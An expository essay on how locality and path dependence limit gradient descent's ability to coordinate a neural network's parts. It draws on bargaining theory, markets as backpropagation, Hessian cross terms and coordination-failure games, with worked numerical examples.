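# How locality and path dependence limit gradient descent's power to coordinate the parts of a neural network

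## What does it mean to say that gradient descent coordinates the parts of a network?

Gradient descent is the standard method for training a neural network, the kind of program behind modern language models and image recognisers. A neural network turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A large network has billions of weights, and what it can do depends almost entirely on their values, which no programmer sets by hand.

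Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. At each step, gradient descent calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight alone moved by a tiny amount. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and shifts it further where the effect is larger. The gradient is the list of these effects, one per weight. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward sweep through the network. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a sample of the data at each step.

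A network with two weights is enough to show the arithmetic. The network multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the loss is $(1-uv)^2$. With starting weights $u=0.5$ and $v=1$, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The derivative of the loss is $-2(1-uv)v=-1$ with respect to $u$ and $-2(1-uv)u=-0.5$ with respect to $v$. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 therefore raises $u$ to 0.6 and $v$ to 1.05, which raises the output to 0.63 and lowers the loss to about 0.137.

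The formula for the effect of $u$ contains $v$, and vice versa, so the effect of a small change in one weight depends on the other's value. The marginal contribution of a part is the change in loss from a very small change in that part, with all other parts held fixed. Two parts are complementary when one reduces the loss more because the other is present.

A part can be larger than a single weight. A circuit, for instance, is a group of weights and units that together carry out one identifiable computation. In a language model, a circuit might find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of the word that followed it. Such a circuit has stages, and the stage that finds the earlier occurrence lowers the loss only if a later stage uses the result.

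The claim that gradient descent coordinates the parts of a network can mean only that training ends with parts that work together. Nobody disputes this, since trained networks work. A stronger and more interesting claim is that training gets about as much out of the parts as a global planner would, meaning an imagined optimiser that can compare all joint settings of the weights and choose the best.

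### Minds as coalitions

The stronger claim matters partly because some theorists describe an agent as a group of subagents, which are parts that can themselves be usefully described as having goals. If that description fits trained networks, a natural question is whether the subagents cooperate.

*Why Subagents?*, an essay on the theory of rational choice, develops the idea from an example about pizza. A diner will not swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. No single scale of value for toppings produces that pattern, but a committee of two does if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and any change needs the consent of both. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together, but never one topping for the other. The essay generalises this to any preferences over finitely many options, provided the preferences contain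 no cycles. Some committee that acts only by unanimous consent, and whose members each have an ordinary scale of value, reproduces them.

Where such a committee ends up can depend on where it began. According to the essay, markets have the same property, because the distribution of wealth among traders depends on past trades, and the traders will not vote to redistribute it. *Coalitional agency* extends this picture to goals that bargain with one another and early subagents that lock in their influence. *Hierarchical Agency*, which uses the word "superagent" for the whole that subagents make up, says that nobody yet has a good mathematical formalism for such systems.

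The pizza committee wastes nothing by refusing the swap, because the swap would leave one member worse off. But suppose the mushroom-lover would pay a lot for the swap, the pepperoni-lover would accept a little, and neither knows how much the other would pay or accept. Both could gain from a paid swap, but they might fail to agree on one. That would be a bargaining failure, in which parties with different interests lose a gain from trade because they hide what they know or hold out for a better share. Economists know a lot about how large such losses have to be.

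### What private information costs two bargainers

The central result is a theorem from Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) about one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object. The theorem assumes that each party knows what the object is worth to itself but knows the other's value only as a random draw from a known range. The draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Either party may walk away if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose from taking part, and no outsider puts in money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

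People can invent endless rules for haggling, but Myerson and Satterthwaite can rule out every procedure by using the revelation principle. For any game and any equilibrium of it, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, a broker could ask both sides for their true values and then carry out what their strategies prescribe for the values they report. If either side could gain by lying to the broker, the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. So it is enough to study procedures in which honest reporting is each side's best choice.

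Getting both sides to report their values honestly takes more surplus than efficient trade creates. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* works this out for a buyer and a seller whose values are both uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. If they traded whenever the buyer's value exceeded the seller's, the expected gain would be 1/6. A buyer with a high value can pose as one with a lower value in the hope of a better price, so the procedure must leave high-value buyers enough surplus to remove that incentive. In a fully efficient procedure, this surplus is $v^2/2$ for a buyer of value $v$, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The buyer therefore needs the entire gain from trade, and by the same reasoning so does the seller. This leaves a shortfall of 1/6, which is exactly the smallest subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite find would make efficient trade possible.

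Without the subsidy, the two sides lose some of the gains from trade. Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied a simple game for this uniform case. Buyer and seller name prices simultaneously, and if the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, the seller, with value $s$, asks $\tfrac{2}{3}s+\tfrac{1}{4}$, and the buyer, with value $b$, offers $\tfrac{2}{3}b+\tfrac{1}{12}$. Suppose the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. The seller asks about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 0.2. In general, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised game gives higher expected gains in this case.

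*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) gives the buyer and seller's total expected gain as 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. They trade in 9/32 of cases, although trade would be worthwhile in half. They therefore miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but lose only 16% of the value, because the trades they miss would have gained them little.

These figures are an upper limit. The same price-naming game has many other equilibria, some with hardly any trade, and real bargainers may not reach an equilibrium at all. Crawford shows that if each trader naively assumes the other names a price at random, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which happens in one case in eight. The gains then total 1/12, half of what is possible. Other distributions of values can also lower the upper limit. How far was an open question until Liu,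 Qin and colleagues (2026) proved, in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, that the best procedure always achieves at least half of the possible gains when the two values are independent, and that for some distributions it achieves barely more than half. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) obtains the same constant for a wider class of markets that includes the two-person case.

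The theorem depends on its conditions, and economists have found several ways around it. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that the impossibility requires values spread over a continuous range. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, with equal chances, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. With large numbers of buyers and sellers, the loss per person shrinks towards zero, according to the textbook chapter. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* mentions that bringing in an uninformed third party who can cover a deficit can also work when the expected gains are large.

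### The informed planner

The strongest argument that a network's parts have nothing to bargain over is that almost none of the theorem's conditions apply to them.

The argument that honesty costs twice what the trade is worth depends on a buyer and a seller having separate interests, private information and the right to refuse. None of these conditions holds in a network under training. The training program scores every weight by its effect on a single loss, so a circuit gets no separate reward for being large or for surviving. Backpropagation works directly on the weights and the activity they produce, so it doesn't rely on reports of a circuit's value that could be exaggerated. A weight can't refuse an update, because the program computes and applies it. There are also no payments, and so no budget to balance. On this view, gradient descent is like an informed planner with full authority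 over the network's weights.

Gradient training readily reproduces a bargaining failure when there are two payoffs to maximise, so the informed-planner claim has to rest on there being only one. In *Learning equilibrium in bilateral bargaining games*, Bichler, Kohring and colleagues (2022) trained two small neural networks to play the price-naming game, one as buyer and one as seller. Each network followed an estimate of the gradient of its own expected payoff. The researchers usually taught both networks to name their true values for 500 rounds before letting the training run. With uniform values, the pair reliably moved away from their true values and settled on the equilibrium described above, with its gap of 1/4 and its lost trades. (A different learning algorithm, which works on a discretised version of the game, found other equilibria, in which bids move in steps.)

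Some critics of the coalitional picture argue that intelligence is useful because it lets a system form accurate beliefs and pursue goals, so evolution and gradient descent should select subagents only where they serve that purpose. Further optimisation should then gradually remove whatever independence the subagents have, until they work as parts of a single system. The critics cite the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms that works so smoothly that a casual observer takes it for a single jellyfish. They add that a chess program can play well by searching ahead with a fixed scoring rule and no subagents, and that the best learning systems do not look like collections of agents. Defenders of the coalitional picture concede that the two views become equivalent for a perfect planner, but argue that an imperfect one will do better if a part of it can object to a clever plan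 on grounds that the plan leaves out.

This exchange is fairly weak evidence about trained networks. The examples are suggestive, but nobody measures anything inside a network. The critics also assume that training finds the useful structures, which needs its own argument. At each step, gradient descent favours changes that lower the loss from the network's current state, so it doesn't help build a structure that would be very useful once complete but is useless when half-built.

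If the two-weight network from earlier starts at $u=0$ and $v=0$ instead, its output is 0 and its loss is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ is $-2(1-uv)v$, which is zero because $v$ is zero, and the derivative with respect to $v$ is zero because $u$ is zero. Changing either weight alone, by any amount, leaves the loss at 1, but changing both to 1 reduces it to 0. The gradient at the starting point is complete and correct about each weight separately, but it doesn't show what changing both together would do. A global planner would find the answer immediately because it compares joint settings, which requires far more information than the gradient contains. With only 100 weights, each restricted to two possible values, there are about $10^{30}$ joint settings, while the gradient is a list of 100 numbers.

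Defenders of the informed planner can rightly reply that gradient descent takes repeated readings, and that its many small steps can add up to a large joint change if the loss falls along the way. If the same network starts at $u=v=0.1$, each weight has an effect of about $-0.2$. Both weights grow, each makes the other more valuable, and with a small enough step size training moves toward an output of 1. Starting at exactly zero is contrived, and engineers pick random starting weights partly to avoid it. This toy example can't show whether real networks almost never encounter anything like it or encounter subtler versions all the time.

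It does show that "informed" can mean knowing what every weight does now or knowing what a joint change would achieve, and that the case for the planner establishes only the first. It also shows that value can be lost even when nothing is hidden, no interests conflict and no part has a veto, which makes the comparison with buyers and sellers look doubtful from the start. How often does gradient descent leave a network worse off than a joint change would have? When it does, is that inefficient bargaining among the parts or a different kind of failure?

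## What does the gradient tell each part, and what does it leave out?

In a competitive market, the price of a material reflects how much value a little more of it would add to what buyers make from it. Backpropagation computes the same kind of number for every intermediate result in a network. John Wentworth works out the parallel in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, using an imaginary three-company supply chain that turns natural gas into tupperware.

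Company A turns $x$ units of natural gas into $a=\sqrt{x}$ units of ethylene. Company B turns the ethylene into $b=1-\frac{1}{a+1}$ units of polyethylene, and Company C moulds that into $c=\ln b$ units of tupperware. Wentworth made up these formulas to match the lines of a three-step computer program. With $x=4$, they give $a=2$, $b=2/3$ and $c=\ln(2/3)$, or about $-0.41$. (No factory makes a negative amount of tupperware, but adding a constant to C's output would cure that without changing any slope.)

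Backpropagation starts at the end of the chain. A little more polyethylene raises the output at a rate of $1/b=1.5$. A little more ethylene raises the amount of polyethylene at a rate of $1/(a+1)^2=1/9$, so it raises the output at a rate of $1.5\times 1/9=1/6$. A little more gas raises the amount of ethylene at a rate of $1/(2\sqrt{x})=1/4$, so it raises the output at a rate of $1/6\times 1/4=1/24$. At each earlier step, backpropagation multiplies that step's slope by the result for the step after it.

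Now suppose that tupperware sells for 1 per unit and that each company is too small to affect any price. Company C buys polyethylene until the next bit adds only as much revenue as it costs, which happens when the price of polyethylene is $1/b=1.5$. Company B buys ethylene until its price equals the price of polyethylene times $1/9$, which is $1/6$. The same reasoning for Company A puts the price of gas at $1/24$, so the prices equal the derivatives.

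Company A can therefore make the right decision about gas without knowing anything about moulding plastic, because the price of ethylene already reflects the rest of the chain. A gradient likewise gives each part much more information than the overall outcome alone would. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern imagines running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner gets one bit of information about billions of decisions and can't tell which of them were mistakes. Some evolutionary training methods have a similar problem. They try thousands of slightly randomised networks and shift towards the ones that score well, without working out which changes helped. Gwern reports that on Atari games, even a crude use of backpropagation that treats every move in a winning game as good needed 3 to 10 times less play than these methods.

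### How far the market comparison goes

The match is exact at a competitive equilibrium, where every company takes prices as given and has chosen its most profitable quantities, and supply equals demand for every good. It also extends from materials to weights. Suppose Company B has a machine with an adjustable dial, which plays the role of a weight. A small turn of the dial changes B's profit by the change in its polyethylene output times the price of polyethylene. Since that price is the derivative of final output with respect to polyethylene, the change in B's profit equals the change in the whole chain's final output. So if B turns the dial to raise its profit at current prices, it makes the same adjustment as gradient ascent on final output.

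In a network, the units' outputs correspond to goods and the weights correspond to dials. If training reaches a setting where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, the slopes for the weights are zero, just as B gains nothing from turning a well-set dial further. The slopes for the units' outputs can still be nonzero, just as polyethylene still costs 1.5 at equilibrium.

The comparison between markets and backpropagation is much looser away from equilibrium. Wentworth says that out-of-equilibrium prices drive quantities as backpropagation would if the price of tupperware stayed the same however much the chain produced. More generally, he calls a market out of equilibrium "an unusual variant of gradient descent" that uses local information to head roughly downhill, but he doesn't derive its behaviour. Backpropagation computes correct slopes without an equilibrium, at any setting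 of the weights, including the random one at the start of training.

Goods also get used up, unlike a unit's output. Ten later units can all use the same number in full, so backpropagation adds up its effects on the loss through all ten. A tonne of polyethylene goes to only one buyer, so its equilibrium price is what a little more would be worth to any one buyer, not the sum of its value to all of them.

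In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) extend the result to markets with many goods. If the links between suppliers and buyers stay fixed, and firms can predict what their products will sell for, then passing consumers' bids backwards through those links gives the price of every input. Finding equilibrium prices in the first place is harder, and often computationally intractable in standard models of such markets. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that a simple process of price adjustment reaches equilibrium if the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never reduces demand for another. Parts of a network that need each other resemble left and right shoes, which fail this condition because a higher price for one reduces demand for the other.

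### The missing cross terms

A price is a reliable guide only to small changes. In the supply chain, the price of gas at $x=4$ predicts that another 0.24 units would raise the output by 0.01, close to the true rise of 0.0096. It also predicts that another 96 units would raise the output by 4, but the true rise is only 0.31, because each additional unit of gas adds less than the one before.

That error concerns a single quantity. To see what happens when several weights change, write $\delta_i$ for the change in weight $i$ and $g_i$ for the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For moderate changes in the weights, the change in the loss is approximately

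$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i+\frac12\sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2+\sum_{i<j}H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j .$$

The first sum uses only the gradient. In the other two, $H_{ij}$ measures how fast the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves, and the table of these numbers is the Hessian. The second sum corrects for the curvature of the loss along each weight on its own. The last sum contains the cross terms, which describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes in the others. If $H_{ij}$ is negative, the two weights are complementary, because raising one makes raising the other more useful.

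A network with a billion weights has a billion slopes and about $5\times10^{17}$ distinct cross terms. The gradient contains none of the cross terms.

Two weights are enough to show how badly this can mislead. Let $a$ and $b$ now be weights that can each take any value from 0 to 1, and let the change in the loss, compared with leaving both at zero, be

$$\Delta L=0.1a+0.1b-ab .$$

The slope for each weight at zero is $+0.1$, so raising either weight alone increases the loss, by 0.1 if it goes all the way to 1. Raising both to 1 changes the loss by $0.1+0.1-1=-0.8$. Gradient descent from zero pushes both weights down against their lower limit, so they stay there. Unlike the network in the previous section that started with both weights at zero, this one has a slope to follow, but it leads away from the better setting.

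The barrier between the two settings is small. If both weights rise together from zero, the loss increases by at most 0.01, when each weight is 0.1. It returns to its starting value when each is 0.2, then falls all the way to the far corner. The slope for $a$ is $0.1-b$ and the slope for $b$ is $0.1-a$, so gradient descent with small steps reaches the good corner from any start where $a+b$ exceeds 0.2. The bad starts form a triangle covering 2% of the square, so a start drawn evenly from the whole square would almost always reach the good corner, while one drawn from very small values would almost always fail. The same thing can happen in a common-payoff game, where every player receives the same payoff, if no player gains by moving first.

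Gradient descent uses the exact slope of the loss for every weight at the current setting, or an estimate of it in the stochastic form. The exact slopes correctly predict the effect of any sufficiently small change, even one that moves all the weights at once. If both weights in the example rise by 0.001, the slope terms add 0.0002 to the loss and the cross term subtracts only 0.000001. If both rise by 1, the slope terms add 0.2 and the cross term subtracts 1.

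The gradient doesn't contain information about the loss at settings that training never visits. Compare the losses $0.1a+0.1b-ab$ and $0.1a+0.1b$, with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. Both have the same value and gradient at zero, but zero is the best setting for the second loss and 0.8 worse than the best for the first. Any rule that uses only the value and gradient at zero must do the same thing in both cases, so it will miss the best setting for at least one of them.

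Repeated steps coordinate $a$ and $b$ only to a limited extent, because each slope for $a$ reflects only the changes that training has already made to $b$. Apart from random noise, training moves $b$ only in the direction its own slope indicates, so two weights can both stay where they are even if each would become useful once the other moved.

### When marginal prices lead to the best plan

Slopes are a sufficient guide when the loss is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a smooth convex loss, the prediction that the slopes make at one setting $w$ never overstates the loss at any other setting $w'$:

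$$L(w')\ge L(w)+\sum_i g_i\,(w'_i-w_i).$$

If all the slopes at $w$ are zero, the inequality reduces to $L(w')\ge L(w)$. The slopes at $w$ are then enough to show that no other setting has a lower loss, however far away it is and however many weights would have to change to reach it. The two-weight example violates the inequality, because extrapolating from the slopes at zero gives a rise of 0.2 at the far corner, where the loss actually falls by 0.8.

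In economics, the corresponding condition is that any mixture of two workable production plans is also workable. For example, a workshop that can make ten tables or ten chairs in a week must also be able to make five of each. If production meets this condition and buyers' preferences meet a similar one, then under standard assumptions there are prices at which each firm does its part in an efficient plan by maximising its own profit.

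Wentworth's three companies meet the condition because each gets less out of every further unit of input. Suppose instead that Company C could make $b^2$ units of tupperware from $b$ units of polyethylene. At $b=1$, backpropagation would correctly return a slope of 2. But if polyethylene cost 2 per unit, Company C would be spending 2 to make something worth 1. It would do better to buy nothing, and better still to buy three units for 6 and sell the resulting tupperware for 9. No price makes $b=1$ the company's most profitable choice, so a competitive market would never settle there. With increasing returns, the derivative is therefore no longer an equilibrium price.

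Increasing returns are common in real production, if only because of fixed costs. For example, a plant might cost 100 to build and then make items for 1 each, for 80 customers who each value one item at 3. Building the plant and serving everyone would create 240 of value at a cost of 180. But the first item costs 101 and is worth 3, so a planner who considered one item at a time would never begin. If the price equaled the marginal cost of 1, the plant would bring in 80 and lose 100. The owner could cover the fixed cost by charging more, but then the price would no longer equal the slope of the cost curve.

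Complementarity can cause the same trouble even if no single part has increasing returns. In the two-weight example, the loss is linear in either weight when the other is fixed, and it fails to be convex only when both move together. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) studied the shift from mass production to flexible, multi-product factories, which involved new equipment, strategy and organisation. Their method requires neither convexity nor smoothness, so it can handle choices that change in large, discrete steps. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (2012), they warn that changing only a few elements of a strongly complementary system, even to their optimal values, "may even have negative payoffs".

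*The Matrix of Change*, an article for managers, credits the pair with proving that such interactions can make it impossible to introduce a complex new system in a fully decentralised way. The article advises managers to plan the change as a whole. A manager can at least sketch the new factory on paper and estimate its profits before anyone moves a machine. Gradient descent has no comparable step, because it computes slopes only for the current network.

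Complementarity doesn't always do this damage. Add $a^2+b^2$ to the loss in the two-weight example, so that pushing either weight further becomes steadily more costly. The cross term is still $-ab$, and each weight still makes the other more useful. But the loss is now convex and zero really is the best setting, so the slopes at zero give the right answer. In general, a quadratic loss in two weights is convex if neither weight's own curvature is negative and

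$$H_{aa}H_{bb}\ge H_{ab}^2 .$$

The original example has 0 on the left and 1 on the right, while the modified one has 4 and 1. So the fact that two circuits help each other isn't enough to show that gradient descent will fail to develop them. Their interaction also has to be strong compared with the curvature of the loss along each part.

Engineers can't replace gradient descent with a global planner on a large network. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, and nobody knows a general method that quickly finds the best solution to a non-convex problem.

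### What curvature and momentum add

Engineers rarely use plain gradient descent on large models. Fleuret points out in the lecture slides *Stochastic gradient descent* that the plain method relies on a strong assumption about how sharply the loss curves and treats the curvature as the same in every direction. A step that is safe in a sharply curved direction may be far too short in a flat one.

Momentum is a partial remedy. Adam, the most widely used training method for language models, keeps a rolling average of past gradients (*Improved Optimization*, a textbook chapter, explains how). With the default value of 0.9 for this average, a gradient from ten steps ago still counts about a third as much as the latest one. Momentum can carry the weights over a low ridge like the one in the two-weight example if they arrive with enough speed. But it only combines slopes from weight settings that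 training has already visited, so weights starting from rest at zero in that example would build up speed in the wrong direction.

Curvature-based methods use some of the second-order terms that the gradient lacks. Newton's method, the classic example, moves to the point where the second-order approximation has zero slope. In the two-weight example that approximation is exact, including the cross term, so Newton's method uses complete information about the loss. Yet its first step from zero goes to $a=b=0.1$, the top of the ridge between the two corners, where the slopes are zero and the loss is 0.01 higher than at the start. This point is a saddle, since the loss falls if both weights rise or both fall. Newton's method stops there because it solves for any point with zero slope, whether or not it is a minimum. A method that moved in the direction in which the loss curves downwards would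 leave the saddle.

Because of this danger, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature from how the loss depends on the network's output and drops the curvature from how the output depends on the weights. This makes the steps more reliable, but it can discard the information that would reveal a useful joint change. Take the earlier network with output $uv$ and loss $(1-uv)^2$. At $u=v=0$, the Hessian has a cross term of $-2$, which shows that raising both weights would help. That cross term comes entirely from the curvature of $uv$, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is all zeros.

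Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, measured how much curvature information could improve training. They trained language models of up to 150 million weights with very large samples of data at each step. A method that used the full Gauss-Newton matrix reached a target loss in 54 steps, while SOAP, a strong existing method that approximates the curvature within each layer, needed 292. A version that ignored all interactions between layers but treated the curvature within each layer precisely took 78 steps.

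On this evidence, interactions between layers affect training speed, but less than precise curvature within each layer does. The layer-by-layer version also needed smaller step sizes to remain stable, as expected when each layer's update is computed as if the other layers were fixed. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether training misses distant joint improvements, because it compares how many steps each method takes to reach the same loss, and the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out part of the interaction between weights. All the runs also began after a warm-up with a version of Adam, so they skip the earliest stage of training, when half-built parts have the least existing structure to build on.

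Practical methods usually keep even less. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) describes a method that measures the loss at settings other than the current one. Spare computers shift all the weights both ways along random directions and compare the losses. From these comparisons, the method estimates one curvature number per weight and uses it to adjust the size of that weight's step. This can correct a step that is too long or too short, but because the method doesn't estimate cross terms, it can't detect when changing two weights together would lower the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

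## How can parts that share one goal settle on a bad joint outcome?

The two-weight example from the previous section can be understood as a game. One player sets $a$, another sets $b$, and each receives a payoff equal to the fall in the loss. The payoff is 0 if both choose 0, −0.1 if only one chooses 1, and 0.8 if both choose 1. This is a common-payoff game, so the players' interests don't conflict.

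Zero is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can improve the payoff by changing only its own choice. The far corner is one too, because if either player went back to 0 alone, the payoff would fall from 0.8 to −0.1. Ending up at zero is a coordination failure, a stable outcome that is worse for everyone than another outcome that the players can reach only if several of them change together.

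The same description fits any network. The players can be single weights, units or whole circuits, and the payoff is always the reduction in the network's loss. None of this requires weights to have beliefs or preferences. (For Hopfield networks, an older design built from on-off neurons, *Neural networks and games* (2026) proves that stable patterns coincide exactly with Nash equilibria, but there the players choose the neurons' states while the weights stay fixed.)

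### Many learners or one

A single program with access to every weight can fail to coordinate them just as separate players can. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) supports this with a theorem about teams of agents that all receive the same reward. Each agent chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on what it observes and on its own adjustable parameters. After each round of play, it adjusts those parameters along an estimate of the gradient of the team's reward. The theorem shows that a central learner adjusting all the agents' parameters jointly makes exactly the same updates as the team, provided both start from the same parameters and see the same rounds of play.

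The proof uses the fact that the agents choose independently, given what each has observed. The probability of a joint action is therefore a product of individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln P(a_1,\dots,a_m)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln P_i(a_i).$$

The gradient estimate multiplies the reward by the derivative of this logarithm. Agent 3's parameters appear only in the third term, so the other terms vanish when the central learner differentiates with respect to those parameters. The remaining derivative is the one agent 3 would have computed alone, and the reward is the same in both cases, so the updates are identical.

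In an ordinary network with a billion weights, a program that computes the whole gradient makes the same update as a billion separate programs that each compute the slope for one weight, provided they all use the same current weights and data. Backpropagation takes much less computation, but calculating all the slopes together adds no joint planning.

The agents do have to learn simultaneously. In the network with output $uv$ and loss $(1-uv)^2$, a step of size 0.1 from $u=0.5$ and $v=1$ moved $v$ to 1.05. If $u$ moved first, to 0.6, the slope for $v$ would change from $-0.5$ to $-0.48$, and $v$ would move only to 1.048. The difference is tiny, but taking turns over many steps can lead to a different outcome.

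The theorem also restricts the central learner to policies in which the agents choose independently. Without that restriction, a central controller can coordinate the agents' random choices, which separate controllers can't do. Peshkin and colleagues imagine a diner whose ideal diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If one controller picks the drink and another independently picks the food, with the same overall frequencies, 18% of the meals will be vodka with cereal or milk with pickles. The restriction doesn't handicap ordinary training, because the weights have definite values at every step.

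### A safe branch and a risky one

Peshkin and colleagues illustrate the theory with a game from earlier work by Craig Boutilier. The first player chooses between a safe branch, which yields a reward of 5 whatever happens next, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both players choose between two actions. They receive 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the chances that the first and second player choose the first action on the risky branch. The branch is then worth

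$$10(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

At $p=q=1$ the other branch is worth 10, twice as much as the safe branch. But at $p=q=0.6$ it is worth only $10\times0.2\times0.2=0.4$, so the gradient pushes the first player towards the safe branch.

The same gradient also makes the players more likely to match. If $r$ is the chance that the first player takes the risky branch, the expected payoff has slope $20r(2q-1)$ in $p$ and $20r(2p-1)$ in $q$. At $p=q=0.6$ both slopes are $4r$, so $p$ and $q$ rise. But the slope in $r$ is $0.4-5=-4.6$, so $r$ falls, which slows the rise of $p$ and $q$. The outcome depends on whether the players become good enough at matching before the first player stops taking the risky branch.

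If we ignore the small discount that the paper applies to later rewards, this race has an exact solution for very small steps. We assume that $r$ starts at 0.5 and that all three probabilities move in proportion to their slopes. If $p$ and $q$ start at 0.6, $r$ falls to about 0.22, but by then $p$ and $q$ have reached 0.85 and the risky branch is worth 5. After that $r$ rises again, and the players end up with 10. If $p$ and $q$ start at 0.55, $r$ falls to zero when they have reached only about 0.65. The slopes for $p$ and $q$ are then zero as well, because nothing that happens on an unused branch affects the payoff, so the players stay at 5.

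That outcome is a Nash equilibrium. While the first player stays on the safe branch, the second player's choice makes no difference. If the first player switches to the risky branch, it gets at most $10|2q-1|$, which is no more than 5 when $q$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. They can do better only if the second player commits to one action and the first switches branches.

In Peshkin and colleagues' experiment, the trap was only temporary. They calculated each probability from weights, using a formula whose output can approach 0 or 1 but never reach either. In the sample run they show, the players at first moved towards the safe branch. But the risky branch always kept some probability, which left a small slope towards better matching, and all 10 runs ended with a payoff close to 10. The way probabilities are calculated from weights can therefore determine whether gradient training stops at a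 bad equilibrium or only spends a long time near it.

Separate gradient learners also did well in a harder test, a game of simulated soccer on a grid of 30 cells. Two learners played against one opponent with a fixed strategy. Each learner could see only the neighbouring cells and which player had the ball. They learned to use passing. When the researchers removed that option, the team did significantly worse against a defensive opponent and against one that chased the ball. In informal trials against larger teams, however, the learners usually rushed to their own goal and stayed there. The researchers don't say whether a better joint strategy was available, so it's unclear whether this was a coordination failure.

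### Stable against which changes?

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can improve the outcome by moving alone, however far it moves. A local minimum only rules out improvement by sufficiently small changes, but these include changes that several players make at once. In the two-weight example, zero is both a Nash equilibrium and a local minimum.

Peshkin and colleagues proved that some local optima are not Nash equilibria. For example, gradient descent can get stuck with one weight in a shallow valley of the loss, even though a large enough change to that weight alone would reach a deeper valley. This is a limit of local search rather than a failure of coordination, since no other weight would have to change.

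They also claim a result in the other direction, that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient training. (In a strict equilibrium, any player who moves alone makes things worse.) Their proof considers only one player's moves at a time, which isn't enough. Take the shared payoff

$$V(x,y)=3xy-x^2-y^2 .$$

At $x=y=0$ the payoff is 0. Moving $x$ alone lowers it to $-x^2$, and moving $y$ alone lowers it to $-y^2$, so this is a strict Nash equilibrium. But if both players move to 0.1, the payoff rises to 0.01. Each player's slope at that point is $+0.1$, so gradient ascent moves both further from zero. The proof does establish that, for smooth payoffs away from any boundary, all the slopes are zero at the equilibrium. But the equilibrium can still be a saddle, and simultaneous learning can leave it after a small disturbance.

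Whether an outcome is a Nash equilibrium also depends on how we divide the network into players. If a single player controls both $a$ and $b$ in the two-weight example, zero stops being an equilibrium, because that player can jump to the far corner. If a single player controls the whole network, the only equilibria are the best possible settings. Gradient descent takes the same steps however we divide the network, so calling the parts one agent doesn't let training make the jumps that one fully rational agent would make.

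### When sharing the loss is not enough

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, developed a method for situations in which learning agents have different losses and each ends up worse off by minimising its own. Their method lets each agent gradually mix the others' losses into its own. One of their examples has two players who choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, with losses

$$f_1=x_1^2+\frac{1}{x_2^2+\kappa},\qquad f_2=x_2^2+\frac{1}{x_1^2+\kappa}.$$

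With $\kappa=0.1$, each player lowers its own loss by reducing its own number, which raises the other player's loss. The only Nash equilibrium is at zero, where each player has a loss of 10. Complete sharing, where both players minimise the sum of the two losses, solves the problem in this game. Gradient descent then takes both numbers from any start above zero to about 0.95, where each player has a loss of only 1.9.

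In an appendix, Gemp and colleagues give a game in which it doesn't. Two players with a shared payoff choose between two actions. They get 0.75 if the first player chooses action 1 and the second chooses action 2, 1 if they do the reverse, and nothing if they choose the same action. If $p$ and $q$ are the chances that the first and second player choose action 1, the expected payoff is

$$0.75\,p(1-q)+(1-p)\,q .$$

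The slope is $0.75-1.75q$ for $p$ and $1-1.75p$ for $q$. When both follow their slopes in small steps, the gap $p-q$ changes at the rate

$$1.75\left(p-q-\tfrac17\right).$$

If the gap $p-q$ starts above 1/7, it keeps growing until $p=1$ and $q=0$, and the players get 0.75. If it starts below 1/7, it keeps shrinking until $p=0$ and $q=1$, and they get 1. Players who start at $p=0.6$ and $q=0.4$ therefore end at the worse outcome. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and if only one player switches away from the worse one, both get nothing.

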